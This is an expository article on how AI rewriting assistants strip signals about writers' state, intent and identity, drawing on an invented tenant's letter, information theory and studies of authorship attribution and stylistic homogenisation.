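# AI rewriting of human messages and the loss of signals about the writer

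## What a rewriting assistant does and who reads the result

A rewriting assistant is an AI model that takes a person's draft and returns a changed version for the person to send. Some people paste an email into a chatbot such as ChatGPT and ask for a better version, while others press a button in their email program. The new version usually keeps most of the draft's content but changes its spelling, word choice, sentence length and warmth. Readers have long used these features to judge who wrote a text, the writer's mood and purpose, and how much care the writer took. They can therefore learn less about the writer from the new version, even if it keeps every fact in the draft.

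Communication researchers classify AI rewriting as AI-mediated communication. Hancock, Naaman and Levy (2020), in *AI-Mediated Communication*, defined this as communication between people in which a computational agent acts for one of them "by modifying, augmenting, or generating messages". This separates the field from the study of people talking to Siri. Their examples were autocorrect and Gmail's suggested short replies, but the differences they expected among such tools still apply to rewriting assistants: how much the tool changes, what goal it serves, how much it does without the sender's supervision, and whether it works for the sender or the receiver.

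### A message and its polished version

Take an invented tenant, Dan, who writes to his landlord late in the evening:

> hi its flat 6 again. boiler still dead thats 9 days now. rang tues AND thurs and they said someone would ring back, nobody did. im up at 5 for work and boiling a kettle to wash my son its a joke honestly. you were quick enough putting the rent up. just tell me what day. sorry to go on im just so tired of this. dan

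Before sending it he asks a chatbot to make it more professional, and sends this instead:

> Dear Mr Hale, I am writing to follow up on the boiler in Flat 6, which has been out of order for nine days. I called on Tuesday and Thursday but have not yet received a response. As I have a young child at home, I would be grateful if you could confirm a repair date at your earliest convenience. Kind regards, Daniel

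Most of the facts survive. One that does not is the broken promise to ring back, which Dan would want on record if the matter ever came to a dispute. The first message also told its reader a number of things that the second does not:

- Dan is exhausted. He says so, and the run-on sentences bear him out.
- He is angry with the landlord as well as about the boiler. The remark about the rent is a second grievance, and an experienced landlord might see in it a tenant who will soon stop paying or go to the council.
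- He typed fast, probably on a phone, and did not read it over.
- He half expects Mr Hale to find him a nuisance.
- He is Dan. Anyone with a year of texts from flat 6 would know the lower case, the missing apostrophes and the "honestly".

The polished letter also creates some false impressions. For example, "at your earliest convenience" suggests that Dan is patient. Dan may still be glad of the change, because his request for a date now stands out and Mr Hale has less excuse to dismiss the letter as a rant or Dan as uneducated. The guesses a reader might make from his first message were unreliable too, since plenty of people leave out apostrophes when they are neither tired nor in a hurry.

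### Signals given and given off

A signal is a feature of a text that lets a reader infer something about the writer beyond what the text states. In *The Presentation of Self in Everyday Life* (1959), the sociologist Erving Goffman separated the expression a person gives, chiefly in words and on purpose, from the expression a person gives off, which others treat as a symptom of what the person is like or feels. In one of his examples, a crofter's wife in the Shetland Islands served local dishes to a visitor from the mainland and listened politely to his praise. She checked the praise against how fast he lifted his fork to his mouth, which he was less likely to be controlling.

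A deliberate signal is one the writer means to give, such as the care an applicant puts into tailoring a letter to one employer. An incidental signal is one the writer gives without meaning to, such as a habit of punctuation or a sentence that breaks off. These definitions match Goffman's only loosely, since his "given" expressions include the plain content of the words. The two kinds can also be hard to tell apart. Dan's joke about the rent might be a warning or might have slipped out, and Dan himself may not know which. A rewriting assistant gives people control over signals they used to give off unintentionally, including ones they never knew about.

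Rewriting can remove three kinds of signals about the writer, and a text can lose one kind without losing the others. The first kind shows the writer's state, here whether Dan is merely annoyed or close to exhaustion. The second shows his intent, meaning what he is likely to do next and what he wants the letter to achieve. The third shows authenticity, meaning whether the words come from the person who signed the letter and whether the skill and effort they show are that person's own. Some of these signals may survive rewriting in a form that a program could still detect, but determining whether they do requires a formal measure of information.

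### From the writer to the reader

The writer gives a draft to the assistant, which rewrites it, and the reader sees only the version that is sent. Often the writer also tells the assistant something the reader will have no way of noticing, as in the request "make this less angry." The company that runs the chatbot may have better evidence of Dan's state than the man he is writing to has.

Dan sees both versions and could restore whatever matters to him, but an experiment suggests that people seldom do. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write paragraphs of political opinion, gave them an AI model's version of each, and asked them to edit it until it reflected their view. The participants changed the AI text in only 23% of cases, and usually very little. In 63% of cases they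 preferred it to their own paragraph, and in about half of those they said it expressed their opinion better. Convenience is a poor explanation for this preference, since they had already done the writing. A tenant without hot water might read more closely, because the researchers had assigned the topics and the result had no consequences for the participants. Even so, the writer seems to be a weak safeguard against losing what matters in a message.

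A downstream system is any program, person or institution that receives the rewritten text and acts on it. Mr Hale is one, and so are the letting agency's software that sorts repair requests by urgency and a tribunal that reads the correspondence a year later. An overseer is a downstream system whose task is to supervise, such as a moderator, a program that monitors conversations for danger, or an editor who reads referees' reports.

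Readers already receive a good deal of text that AI has helped to write or edit. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) estimated in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* that by late 2024 AI had helped to write about 18% of the text in consumers' complaints about financial services. AI models wrote or heavily edited 21% of the peer reviews at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine learning conference, according to an analysis cited in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026). Neither figure separates drafts that AI reworded from text that it wrote entirely.

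It is less clear how readers will respond once they know that AI rewrites messages. Hancock and colleagues suggested that readers might stop treating style as evidence about the sender, or might keep holding the sender responsible for every word, as they kept blaming people for spelling mistakes after spellcheckers arrived. *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI* (2026) summarises later experiments, which suggest that recipients trust a text less if they believe AI wrote it, and take a sender's admitted use of AI as a sign of low effort and insincerity. People who use the tools themselves find them acceptable for formal messages, such as Dan's letter to his landlord, but inauthentic for messages to people they are close to, which might include a letter to his sister.

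### Four kinds of help

People ask these assistants for quite different things, and the evidence about one request does not carry over to the next.

Even grammar correction, which should be the mildest form of rewriting, can change a writer's meaning. Abdulhai and colleagues took 86 essays on self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, each with comments from a human expert, and had three models revise them. One of the five instructions was to fix surface errors and leave the content alone, but the meaning still shifted significantly. One student had concluded that the benefits of self-driving cars did not outweigh the drawbacks and that America was perhaps not ready for them. The model's "grammar" edit said that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits but kept the claim that America was not ready, so the argument no longer made sense. The models were also given the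 expert's comments, which dealt with claims and evidence as well as wording, so a request for grammar correction alone may change the meaning less.

A user who asks for a rephrasing wants new wording, while one who writes "improve this" also leaves the model to judge what counts as better. In *Voice Under Revision* (2026), van Nuenen gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both requests for 300 personal stories and measured 13 features of style, such as contractions, sentence length and the use of "I". Each feature moved in the same direction under both requests and in all three models. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice made the changes about a third smaller but did not reverse them.

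The fourth kind, drafting from notes, is a borderline case of rewriting because there may be no sentences to rewrite. If Dan had typed "boiler, 9 days, want date", his notes would not have shown that he was tired. The landlord cannot tell whether Dan left out his tiredness or a model deleted it.

Röttger and colleagues compared several of these requests in one experiment. Separate readers, who did not know which paragraphs involved AI, rated the writers and their opinions on scales from 0 to 100 for qualities such as confidence and friendliness. The table shows the average size of the shift, up or down, across 20 such scales.

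| What the model received | What it did | Average shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The writer's full paragraph | Rewrote it | 4.8 |
| The writer's full paragraph | Improved it | 6.0 |
| The writer's bullet points | Wrote a paragraph | 10.2 |
| Only a rating of how far the writer agreed | Wrote a paragraph | 10.5 |

Giving the model the writer's full paragraph made readers' impressions of the writer shift somewhat less, as expected. Giving it bullet points helped surprisingly little. They contained the writer's own reasons, but readers' impressions still shifted almost as much as when the model was given only a number. Readers seem to get most of their impression of a person from the person's own sentences.

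### How many people write this way

A minority of people in the United States regularly use AI to help them write, but the share is growing. YouGov's *AI Usage* (2026), a poll of 1,082 adult citizens in April, found that 54% never used AI tools to help them write and 16% did so at least weekly. YouGov's *Who uses AI to write?* found that since August 2025, the share who never do has fallen from 60% to 51%, while the share of weekly users has risen from 12% to 17%. In a University of Iowa (2026) poll from November 2025, a third of respondents had used AI in the past year to rewrite or polish emails or documents.

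Among the people in the April poll who wrote with AI, 45% had used it to reword particular sentences or phrases, 32% had used it to revise whole documents or messages, and 14% had sent unedited documents or messages written entirely by AI. However, 52% of Americans told YouGov that they had never used AI to write an email to someone and would not consider it. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports an Elon University survey in which 49% of language model users thought AI had improved their written communication and 6% thought it had got worse.

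More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), and writing remains one of the leading uses. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), an earlier analysis of messages, found that writing was the most common work-related use. It made up about 40% of work-related messages, according to a summary by the United Nations University. Two-thirds of all writing requests were to edit, critique or translate text the user had supplied, rather than to compose something new.

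*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Chavda, 2026) reports signs of AI writing or substantial AI editing on one in ten pages of the public web. Nobody has a comparable count for the messages people receive, because researchers cannot sample private inboxes like Mr Hale's.

### Why assistants favour one register

Developers train a chat model in stages. The model first learns to predict the next word across a large body of text. People then compare pairs of its answers and mark the one they prefer. A second program, called a reward model, learns to predict those choices, and the developer adjusts the chat model until its answers score well. This second stage is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

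A rater who compares two versions of a letter has never met the tenant. Dan's "honestly" doesn't help that rater recognize anyone and looks like clutter, so the rater tends to prefer the clean, courteous version. From many thousands of such choices, the model would learn a register that few people object to. Abdulhai and colleagues cite research that links the loss of variety in AI text partly to this kind of training. Such training would also help explain why models from rival companies change drafts in the same direction, since their raters presumably have similar tastes.

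It cannot be the whole cause. Hancock and colleagues describe a study from 2018, years before ChatGPT, which found that a messaging tool's suggested replies were already too cheerful, such as "sounds great!" Users also seem to want much the same thing as the raters, since 63% preferred the AI paragraph to their own. A company might well lose Dan as a customer if its assistant left his letter sounding like him.

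## When rewriting destroys information and when the information can be recovered

If Mr Hale can't tell from the polished letter that Dan is exhausted, there are two possible reasons. The letter may contain no trace of the exhaustion, in which case no reader could find it. Or it may contain a trace that Mr Hale doesn't recognise but a program trained on thousands of polished letters would. Better software can solve only the second problem, so anyone who relies on rewritten text needs to know which problem they have. Information theory, the branch of mathematics that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, makes this distinction precise.

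### Uncertainty in bits

Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. For a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability p, the uncertainty, or entropy, is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

The entropy of a yes-or-no question, H(p), is 0 bits when the answer is certain and 1 bit when p, the probability of "yes", is one half. If one writer in ten is in distress, a reader who hasn't yet read a writer's message has H(0.1), or about 0.469 bits, of uncertainty about whether that writer is in distress.

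Reading a message usually lowers that figure, and mutual information is the size of the average drop. If W is the writer's state and T is the text, then

I(W; T) = H(W) − H(W | T)

where H(W | T) is the uncertainty that remains, on average, after reading. The result is 0 if the text reveals nothing about distress. In this example it cannot exceed 0.469, which it reaches only if the text always gives the answer away. The figure also belongs to one question at a time: Dan's polished letter carries all the information in his draft about which flat he lives in and perhaps none about how tired he is.

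### What an assistant can add

Suppose a rewriting assistant has no data about the writer apart from the draft. The writer's state can then affect the new version only by way of the draft, and a theorem called the data processing inequality applies. With D for the draft and R for the rewritten version,

I(W; R) ≤ I(W; D)

Rewriting can preserve or reduce the information a message contains about its writer, but it cannot add any. Anyone who has the draft could run the same assistant on it and get a version as informative as the one the reader received, so the draft must be at least as informative as the rewrite. This is true however capable the model is, even if it makes random choices.

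A landlord who gives up on Dan's unpunctuated typing might well learn more from the tidy letter, which seems to conflict with the theorem. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) explains this kind of case with intercepted enemy messages. In Shannon's sense, an encrypted message contains as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it. Nobody has unlimited computing power, so the paper proposes measuring only the information that a given reader can use with a given set of methods. Processing such as decryption can increase this usable information, but, as *Data Checklist* (2024) points out, it only makes what was already there easier to use. A rewrite can therefore help a hurried landlord, but it cannot give him evidence about Dan that a patient reader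 could never have found in the draft.

The theorem's condition often fails in practice, because some chatbots keep notes on earlier conversations and an assistant inside an email program may have access to years of sent mail. If Dan had once told his chatbot that his son has asthma, the polished letter might mention it, and Mr Hale would learn something that was not in the draft. Personal style can return in the same way. *Privacy Personalization Trade offs in LLMs* (2026) found that when paraphrases were personalised with an author's own writing, the features that made them sound more like the author also made the author easier to identify. A wider version of the inequality still holds, since the letter cannot contain more about Dan than the draft combined with the assistant's other data, which include his instruction to the chatbot.

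The decision to use an assistant can also be informative. If tenants polished their letters only when they feared eviction, a polished letter would be evidence of fear, whatever the draft had looked like. Mr Hale could use that evidence only if he knew about the habit and could recognise a polished letter.

### A filter that looks for distress

An invented example shows how much information a rewriting assistant can remove without anyone noticing. A charity that advises tenants receives 1,000 messages, 100 of them from people in distress. One signal of distress is a sentence that breaks off halfway, which appears in 60% of the messages from distressed people and 10% of the others. The charity's filter flags every message with such a sentence. It flags 150 messages, 60 from people in distress and 90 from others, so 40% of the flagged messages come from people in distress.

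The mutual information is the initial uncertainty minus the average uncertainty left after filtering. A flagged message has a 40% chance of coming from someone in distress, which leaves 0.971 bits of uncertainty. This is more than the initial 0.469 bits because the charity was fairly confident that any given writer was fine, but is less sure about the writer of a flagged message. An unflagged message has a 40 in 850 chance, or 4.7%, which leaves 0.274 bits. The average, weighted by group size, is 0.378 bits, so the filter provides 0.469 − 0.378 = 0.091 bits per message.

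Now suppose every writer starts using an assistant that repairs broken sentences in 80% of the messages that have them, regardless of the writer.

| | Original messages | Rewritten messages |
|---|---|---|
| Messages flagged | 150 | 30 |
| Distressed writers flagged | 60 | 12 |
| Distressed writers missed | 40 | 88 |
| Share of flags that are right | 40% | 40% |
| Information per message (bits) | 0.091 | 0.014 |

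The filter has lost about 84% of its information, but its precision (the share of flags that are right) is unchanged because the assistant repairs the sentences of distressed and calm writers at the same rate. A manager who checks the filter by reading the flagged messages would find four in ten correct, as before, and conclude that it works. The manager might notice that there are fewer flags, but could take this to mean that fewer tenants are distressed.

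The charity could discover the problem by reading a random sample of the unflagged messages. The share from distressed people has risen from 4.7% to 9.1%, though the charity would probably have to read several hundred messages to be confident of this. It would get an earlier warning if the assistant repaired the two groups' messages at different rates. If the assistant repaired 80% of the distressed writers' messages but only 40% of the others, precision would fall to 18%, and even a manager who read only the flagged messages would notice a change.

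### Deletion, shift, pooling and replacement

In the charity's case, the assistant deleted the signal from 48 messages by distressed writers. If nothing else in those messages indicates distress, no later reader can recover it from the rewritten text. The only remedies rely on the original draft or the writer, such as keeping the draft or asking the writer directly.

A uniform shift destroys less information. If a program scores the anger in letters from 0 to 10 and an assistant lowers every score by 3, a tenant who would have scored 8 scores 5, and his calmer neighbour drops from 6 to 3. Their order and the gap between them stay the same, so a landlord who knows about the shift can add the 3 back. This correction fails at the bottom of the scale, where everyone who started at 3 or below ends up at 0. It also fails while only some tenants use the assistant and the landlord can't tell which,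 because a score of 5 could come from a mildly annoyed tenant who wrote unaided or a furious one who had help.

Pooling makes different writers look alike. An assistant might rewrite both a distressed tenant's "please can someone just ring me" and a busy tenant's "call me when you can" as "I would appreciate a call at your convenience." The new sentence keeps the request, but nobody can tell from it which message the tenant wrote.

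Real assistants seem to shift texts in a common direction and also make them more alike. In van Nuenen's study, three models moved all 13 features of style in a common direction. On a larger set of 58 features, Claude Sonnet 4.6 narrowed the spread between texts on 78% of them, and the other two models on 60% and 74%. Information can survive a narrower spread. If rewriting only halved every writer's distance from the average, a program that measured precisely could double it to recover the original. Information is lost when the remaining differences are too small to distinguish from the model's random choices of wording.

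Van Nuenen also tried to match each rewritten story to its source by finding the original with the most similar style. This worked for 14.3% of GPT-5.4's rewrites, 1.7% of Claude's and 1.0% of Gemini's, compared with 0.3% for guessing. These figures probably overstate the loss because the test compared rewrites directly with originals, so any shift in style that all the rewrites shared would have made them look more like the wrong originals. Subtracting the average shift before matching would show how many of the failures came from pooling.

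The fourth possibility is that rewriting replaces the old marker with a new one, so the information survives but the existing filter misses it. Suppose the charity's writers use an assistant that turns every broken sentence into "I am finding this hard to put into words" and never uses that phrase otherwise. The existing filter, which looks for broken sentences, would flag nobody. A filter that looked for the new phrase would flag the same 150 messages, including the same 60 from distressed writers, and would provide the same 0.091 bits.

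### Programs that learned from unassisted text

The old filter's failure is an example of training mismatch, in which a program does badly on rewritten text because it was trained on unassisted text, even though the information may still be there. Mismatch can also follow a uniform shift, if the program keeps a threshold set for the old scores. The possibility of mismatch limits what a common kind of experiment can prove.

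Some researchers train a program on original texts, check that it works on other originals, and then test it on rewritten ones. Malik and Awan (2026), in *The Assistant Erased You*, tested author recognition this way, and Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, tested the prediction of writers' personal traits. The resulting drop in accuracy is the right figure for anyone who plans to keep using the old program. But it combines the effect of lost information with the effect of a mismatch between the training texts and the rewritten ones, and this design can't separate the two.

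Ranking different kinds of rewriting by the drop can even put them in the wrong order. The assistant that replaced broken sentences with a stock phrase preserved all the information, while the one that deleted them destroyed most of it. But the charity's old filter finds no distressed writers after replacement and 12 after deletion, which makes replacement look worse. Giving the program more messages from each writer, as Malik and Awan also did, doesn't solve this problem, since a program that consistently misreads rewritten text will keep making the same mistake.

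Estimates of usable information have the same weakness. As *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) states explicitly, these estimates assume that the texts used to find the best program come from the same distribution as the texts used to test it. Researchers who rewrite only the test texts break that assumption.

Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained models to guess scientists' native languages from the abstracts of their English papers. The accuracy of their best model fell from 73% on papers published up to 2015 to 63% on papers from 2023 to 2025. They considered whether the model was just unused to recent writing, but pointed out that accuracy had already fallen on papers from 2016 to 2022, a period that partly overlapped with its training data. This is a fair argument about the earlier decline, but it is much weaker for papers from 2023 onwards because the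 training data stopped in 2021, before ChatGPT existed.

### Retraining on rewritten text

In a better test, researchers rewrite a whole collection of texts whose writers they know, train a new program on part of the rewritten collection, and test it on the rest. If the new program does as well as the original program did on the original texts, the original program did worse on rewritten texts only because it was trained on unrewritten ones. If the new program does no better on the rewritten texts than the original program did, retraining has recovered nothing.

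Privacy researchers already run this test to find out whether rewriting can hide an author from a determined opponent. They call a program trained on the original texts a static attacker and one trained on rewritten texts an adaptive attacker. *Spend Your Budget Wisely* (2025) describes the static attacker as the less capable of the two because it represents someone who doesn't know how the text was rewritten.

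Meisenbacher, Chevli and Matthes (2025), in *On the Impact of Noise in Differentially Private Text Rewriting*, used both attackers on a tool that removes one sentence of a document at a time and has a language model write a replacement to fit the rest. The documents were reviews by 10 users of the site Yelp and emails by 28 employees of the energy company Enron. Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *I Am No One*, studied nine people who had written many Google reviews in Illinois. Their language model first described each person's style from five samples and then rewrote the reviews to suppress it. The table shows how well the programs identified the writers, measured by an F1 score, which rises towards 100 as a program finds more of each writer's texts and attributes fewer texts to the wrong writer.

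| Writers | Original text | Rewritten text, old program | Rewritten text, retrained program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp reviewers (Meisenbacher and colleagues) | 96 | 25 | 71 |
| Google reviewers (Khan and colleagues) | 77 | 21 | 35 |
| Enron employees (Meisenbacher and colleagues) | 46 | 18 | 18 |

Retraining recovered nearly two-thirds of the apparent loss for the Yelp reviewers, about a quarter for the Google reviewers, and almost nothing for the Enron employees. The same tool rewrote the Yelp and Enron texts, so how much of the apparent loss is mismatch and how much is true loss depends on the texts as well as the tool. Retraining may have recovered less for Enron partly because the program had only about 440 emails per person to learn from, compared with about 1,700 reviews per person for Yelp. Because the recovered share varies this much, no single correction factor could turn the results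 of the older kind of experiment into estimates of true loss.

The old program's scores on the Yelp reviews also put two real tools in the wrong order. Meisenbacher and colleagues tested two tools that add randomness to satisfy differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much an output can reveal about its input. DP-BART adds noise to a model's internal representation of the text, while DP-Prompt has a model paraphrase the text and makes its word choices more random. In one setting of each tool, the old program scored 17 on DP-BART's output and 20 on DP-Prompt's, which suggests that DP-BART hid the reviewers slightly better. After retraining, the program scored 61 on DP-BART's output and 19 on DP-Prompt's. DP-BART had left most of the evidence in a form the old program couldn't use, while retraining recovered nothing from DP-Prompt's output.

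These tools differ from ordinary rewriting assistants. Khan and colleagues designed theirs to hide the author, and the sentence-replacing tool never receives the sentence it replaces. An assistant that Dan asks for a more professional letter isn't designed to hide him and works from his own words, so it may well preserve more information about him. The experiments show that mismatch can account for most of a measured loss or hardly any of it. Finding out how much it accounts for in everyday polishing would require the same retraining on text from everyday assistants.

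### Limits of the retraining test

If a program succeeds after retraining, the rewritten text contains something useful, but the success alone doesn't show what it is. Khan and colleagues suspected that their program for identifying authors relied on topic as well as style. A program that recognised Dan only because he wrote about his boiler would have recovered nothing about how he writes, and it would fail when he wrote about something else. Researchers can reduce this risk by testing the program on topics absent from its training data.

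Failure after retraining is also inconclusive, because a program's score measures only what that program could extract from the examples it had. In Xu and colleagues' terms, a different reader might be able to use more. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked leading AI models to name the author of a single text using only their general knowledge, with no writing samples or list of candidates. The researchers then had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite the texts to make the author's style harder to identify.

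On private peer reviews, the models' success at identifying the writer fell from about 41% to 15% after rewriting. But for 34 stories by authors it rated as very familiar, Claude Opus 5.5 named the author of 32 before rewriting and an average of 27.5 afterwards. These models had no special training on rewritten text, though much of what they recognised may have been subject matter. Even so, the results show that one program's failure to identify a writer is weak evidence that the writer has become untraceable, especially if the writer is well known.

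Outside the laboratory, the charity could retrain its filter only if it had rewritten messages from people whose state it knew, and only if the new marker stayed the same. But its clients use several assistants, and the companies that run them replace the underlying models every few months. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) documents a related problem in programs that look for signs of AI rewriting in scientific abstracts. One experiment trained such programs on rewrites by up to 23 successive model versions and then counted how many rewrites by the newest version they missed. The programs wrongly flagged about 1% of the human-written abstracts throughout, so a check on false alarms would not have shown how many rewrites they missed. A charity whose filter looked for "I am finding this hard to put into words"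 would be just as exposed if an update made the assistant use a different phrase.

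## Style: how much rewritten texts come to resemble one another

If an assistant changed every tenant's style by the same amount, Mr Hale could still tell his tenants apart. He would have more trouble if the assistant made everyone's sentences about fifteen words long. Researchers test how close real assistants come to this by counting features of style before and after rewriting.

Style here means the features of a text that can vary while its content stays the same. A program can measure many of them, including punctuation, sentence length and structure, vocabulary range, and the share of function words (small grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "but"). Adding the missing apostrophes to Dan's message, for example, would change its style but not its content, which includes his nine days without a boiler.

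Homogenisation means that texts by different writers become more alike. Researchers usually measure it by variance, the average squared distance from the mean. Suppose three tenants write letters whose sentences average 6, 12 and 24 words, and an assistant changes these averages to 13, 15 and 17. The variance falls from 56 to about 2.7, while the mean rises only from 14 to 15. These changes don't make the letters worse, and may make all three easier to read.

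Early experiments found the same combination of better texts and less variety. Doshi and Hauser found that ideas from a model improved individual stories but made them more alike, as *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) recounts. Padmakumar and He found less variety among argumentative essays when people wrote them with a model trained to follow instructions. Anderson and colleagues found that people who used a model to think of ideas came up with more similar ideas as a group, even though each felt more productive. In all three experiments the model helped people compose something new, so the results are only indirect evidence about rewriting a finished draft.

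### Measuring complexity

Sourati and colleagues studied rewriting itself, on a much larger scale, in a preprint posted in February 2025 and published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. The study covers more than 880,000 texts, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher. The texts come from seven datasets, including Reddit stories, local news, research abstracts and speeches in the US Congress. The researchers used most of them only to track trends over time and had AI models rewrite a few thousand.

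The study measures the complexity of each text in five ways:

- the chance that two words drawn at random from the text are the same
- the entropy of its vocabulary, meaning how hard it is to guess a word drawn at random
- the number of different words divided by the total number of words
- the number of words that occur only once
- the average distance between words that are grammatically linked, such as a verb and its subject.

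Four of these measures concern vocabulary and one concerns grammar, so the study would miss much of what makes Dan recognisable, such as his lower case. The vocabulary measures also depend on length, because a longer text repeats more of its words. If assistants make long and short texts more similar in length, the scores could converge even if writers kept their own preferences in vocabulary.

### Writing before and after ChatGPT

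The first part of the study asks whether the variance of complexity changed after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. For each month from January 2018, Sourati and colleagues calculated the variance across that month's texts, and then fitted the equation

variance = a + b × (months since the start) + c × (1 after the launch, 0 before) + d × (months since the launch)

Here b is the trend before the launch, c is any sudden jump at the launch, and d is any change in the trend afterwards. Without b, a decline that began years before ChatGPT would look like an effect of ChatGPT. The table gives the preprint's results.

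| Texts | Number | Jump at the launch | Trend after the launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local news on Patch.com | 379,583 | Sharp fall | Slight further fall |
| Reddit stories | 318,490 | None detected | Fall |
| Computer science abstracts | 80,238 | None detected | Existing fall became almost three times as steep |

Scimex's *Chatbots are making our writing more similar* (2026), a summary for journalists, describes a sharp drop in variety when ChatGPT launched and a sustained effect afterwards. In the preprint, only the news articles show the sharp drop, and they are the least convincing case. Few local reporters could have taken up ChatGPT within weeks, and a change in how Patch edited or selected its articles could have caused the same drop. The gradual declines on Reddit and in the abstracts fit the spread of a new tool better.

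The researchers also estimated what share of each month's texts AI had written, using a detector that looks for unusually predictable prose. They then tested whether adding this share to past variance improved predictions of variance 1 to 20 months later. It did at delays of 5 to 8 months for the abstracts and 14 months for Reddit, but at no delay for the news articles. About one in 20 delays would pass the usual 5% threshold by chance, so the Reddit result is weak evidence. The four consecutive delays for the abstracts are stronger evidence, but they don't prove that AI caused the fall in variance.

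The preprint found that the average text became more complex after the launch, while the variance in complexity fell. Scimex also says that AI use reduced the complexity of language, which contradicts the finding about the average text.

Trends like these cannot isolate the effect of rewriting, because they also include texts that AI wrote from scratch and texts by people who have picked up its habits. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model’s Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, analysed more than 737,000 hours of podcast conversation screened for unscripted speech. Words that ChatGPT favours, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became abruptly more common after its release. In a separate experiment with 496 people, participants adopted some of a bot's words after a brief chat with it. Some of the convergence since 2022 may therefore come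 from people who wrote without AI.

### Controlled rewrites

Sourati and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing each text with its own rewritten version. They took 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 research abstracts from before ChatGPT's launch and had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite them. Using two separate prompts, they told the models either to rephrase the text or to give it the best syntax and grammar and make any other necessary revisions. They later did the same with four collections of texts by people whose personal traits they knew.

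Nature Asia reports that rewriting reduced the variance in complexity by 21–50% in the published study. Because variance uses squared distances, a typical text's distance from the average shrank by less, about 11–29%.

The preprint's results were more mixed. It tested 36 combinations of dataset, model and prompt. The variance fell significantly in 23 and rose in six, mostly by small amounts. The results ranged from a 58% fall, when Gemini rephrased speeches in Congress, to a 31% rise, when Llama 3 corrected essays people wrote in response to news stories. Unless the results changed a lot before publication, the range of 21–50% can't cover every combination.

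None of the six tests on the responses to news stories found a significant change in variance, but only 57 people wrote those essays, so the tests could have missed a real fall. GPT-3.5 also left the variance of 2,348 stream-of-consciousness essays almost unchanged, and sample size can't explain that result. Gemini reduced the variance of the same essays by at least a quarter under both prompts. Homogenisation is common in these experiments, but it depends on the model and the kind of text.

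The rewritten texts mostly kept their original meaning. Nature Asia reports that 87% of them scored above 0.95 for similarity in meaning to the original, where 1 is a perfect match. Such scores depend heavily on the program that calculates them. *Quantifying the Risks of LLM- and Tool-assisted Rephrasing to Linguistic Diversity* (Wang and Spitz, 2025) scored the same set of AI rewrites with two programs and got averages of 0.91 and 0.98. A text may also score high despite a small but important change, such as the reversed conclusion in the student's essay on self-driving cars. In the preprint, four people compared 20 rewritten stories with the originals and found almost no differences in content, which is more reassuring, though the sample is small.

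### What newer models change

The three models that Sourati and colleagues used are now several generations old. Van Nuenen ran his experiment in March 2026 with models that were current at the time, and they still made texts more alike in style. The table shows the average change across his three models in nine of his 13 features when he asked them to improve a story but keep its meaning. It leaves out the other four features, which measure repetition and letter patterns.

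| Feature | Average change |
|---|---|
| Dashes | +326% |
| Commas | +67% |
| Vocabulary diversity | +53% |
| Emotion words | +14% |
| Word length | +9% |
| Sentence length | +7% |
| Function words | −8% |
| First-person pronouns | −9% |
| Contractions | −31% |

The figure for dashes is so large partly because the originals had few of them. The share of stories with at least one dash rose from 26% to 72%. Commas rose from about 8 per story to 13.

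One person wrote "I can't stop crying" about a break-up, and GPT-5.4 changed it to "I cannot stop crying". The meaning is the same, but the rewrite is more formal and sounds less immediate. The models also changed how people told their stories. In the rewrites, narrators described fewer actions as they happened, used "because" and similar words less often, and looked back on events more, in more abstract terms.

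All three models shifted the stories in the same direction, but the size of the shift depended a good deal on the model. The average feature moved by 0.60 standard deviations with GPT-5.4, 1.29 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 1.45 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, where the standard deviation measures how much a feature ordinarily varies between stories.

Van Nuenen argues that the models move texts towards one register, making informal texts more formal and formal ones slightly less so. His evidence is that GPT-5.4 removed contractions from transcripts of spoken stories but added a few to written recollections, which had fewer to begin with. However, it also added contractions to the Reddit posts, which already had the most of the three kinds of text. The other features also give his argument little support, since they changed in the same direction in all three.

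### Asking for the author's voice

A user who dislikes these changes can ask the model to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone, as van Nuenen did in his third prompt. This made the changes about a third smaller on average. It reduced the changes in emotion words and word length by about 55%, but those in first-person pronouns and function words by only 10–15%. With GPT-5.4 and Claude, the trend in contractions and sentence length even reversed slightly. The models almost stopped removing descriptions of action but kept removing "because". Van Nuenen concludes that users have more control over what a model adds than over what it removes. If he is right, Dan could ask the model to keep his voice and get fewer flourishes, but he would still lose some of his small words.

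Under this prompt, Claude's rewrites stayed closer to the originals on average but became more like one another. Claude narrowed the spread between texts on 95% of style features, up from 78% without the request, and the median fall in variance grew from 26% to 34%. GPT-5.4 and Gemini showed little or no such effect.

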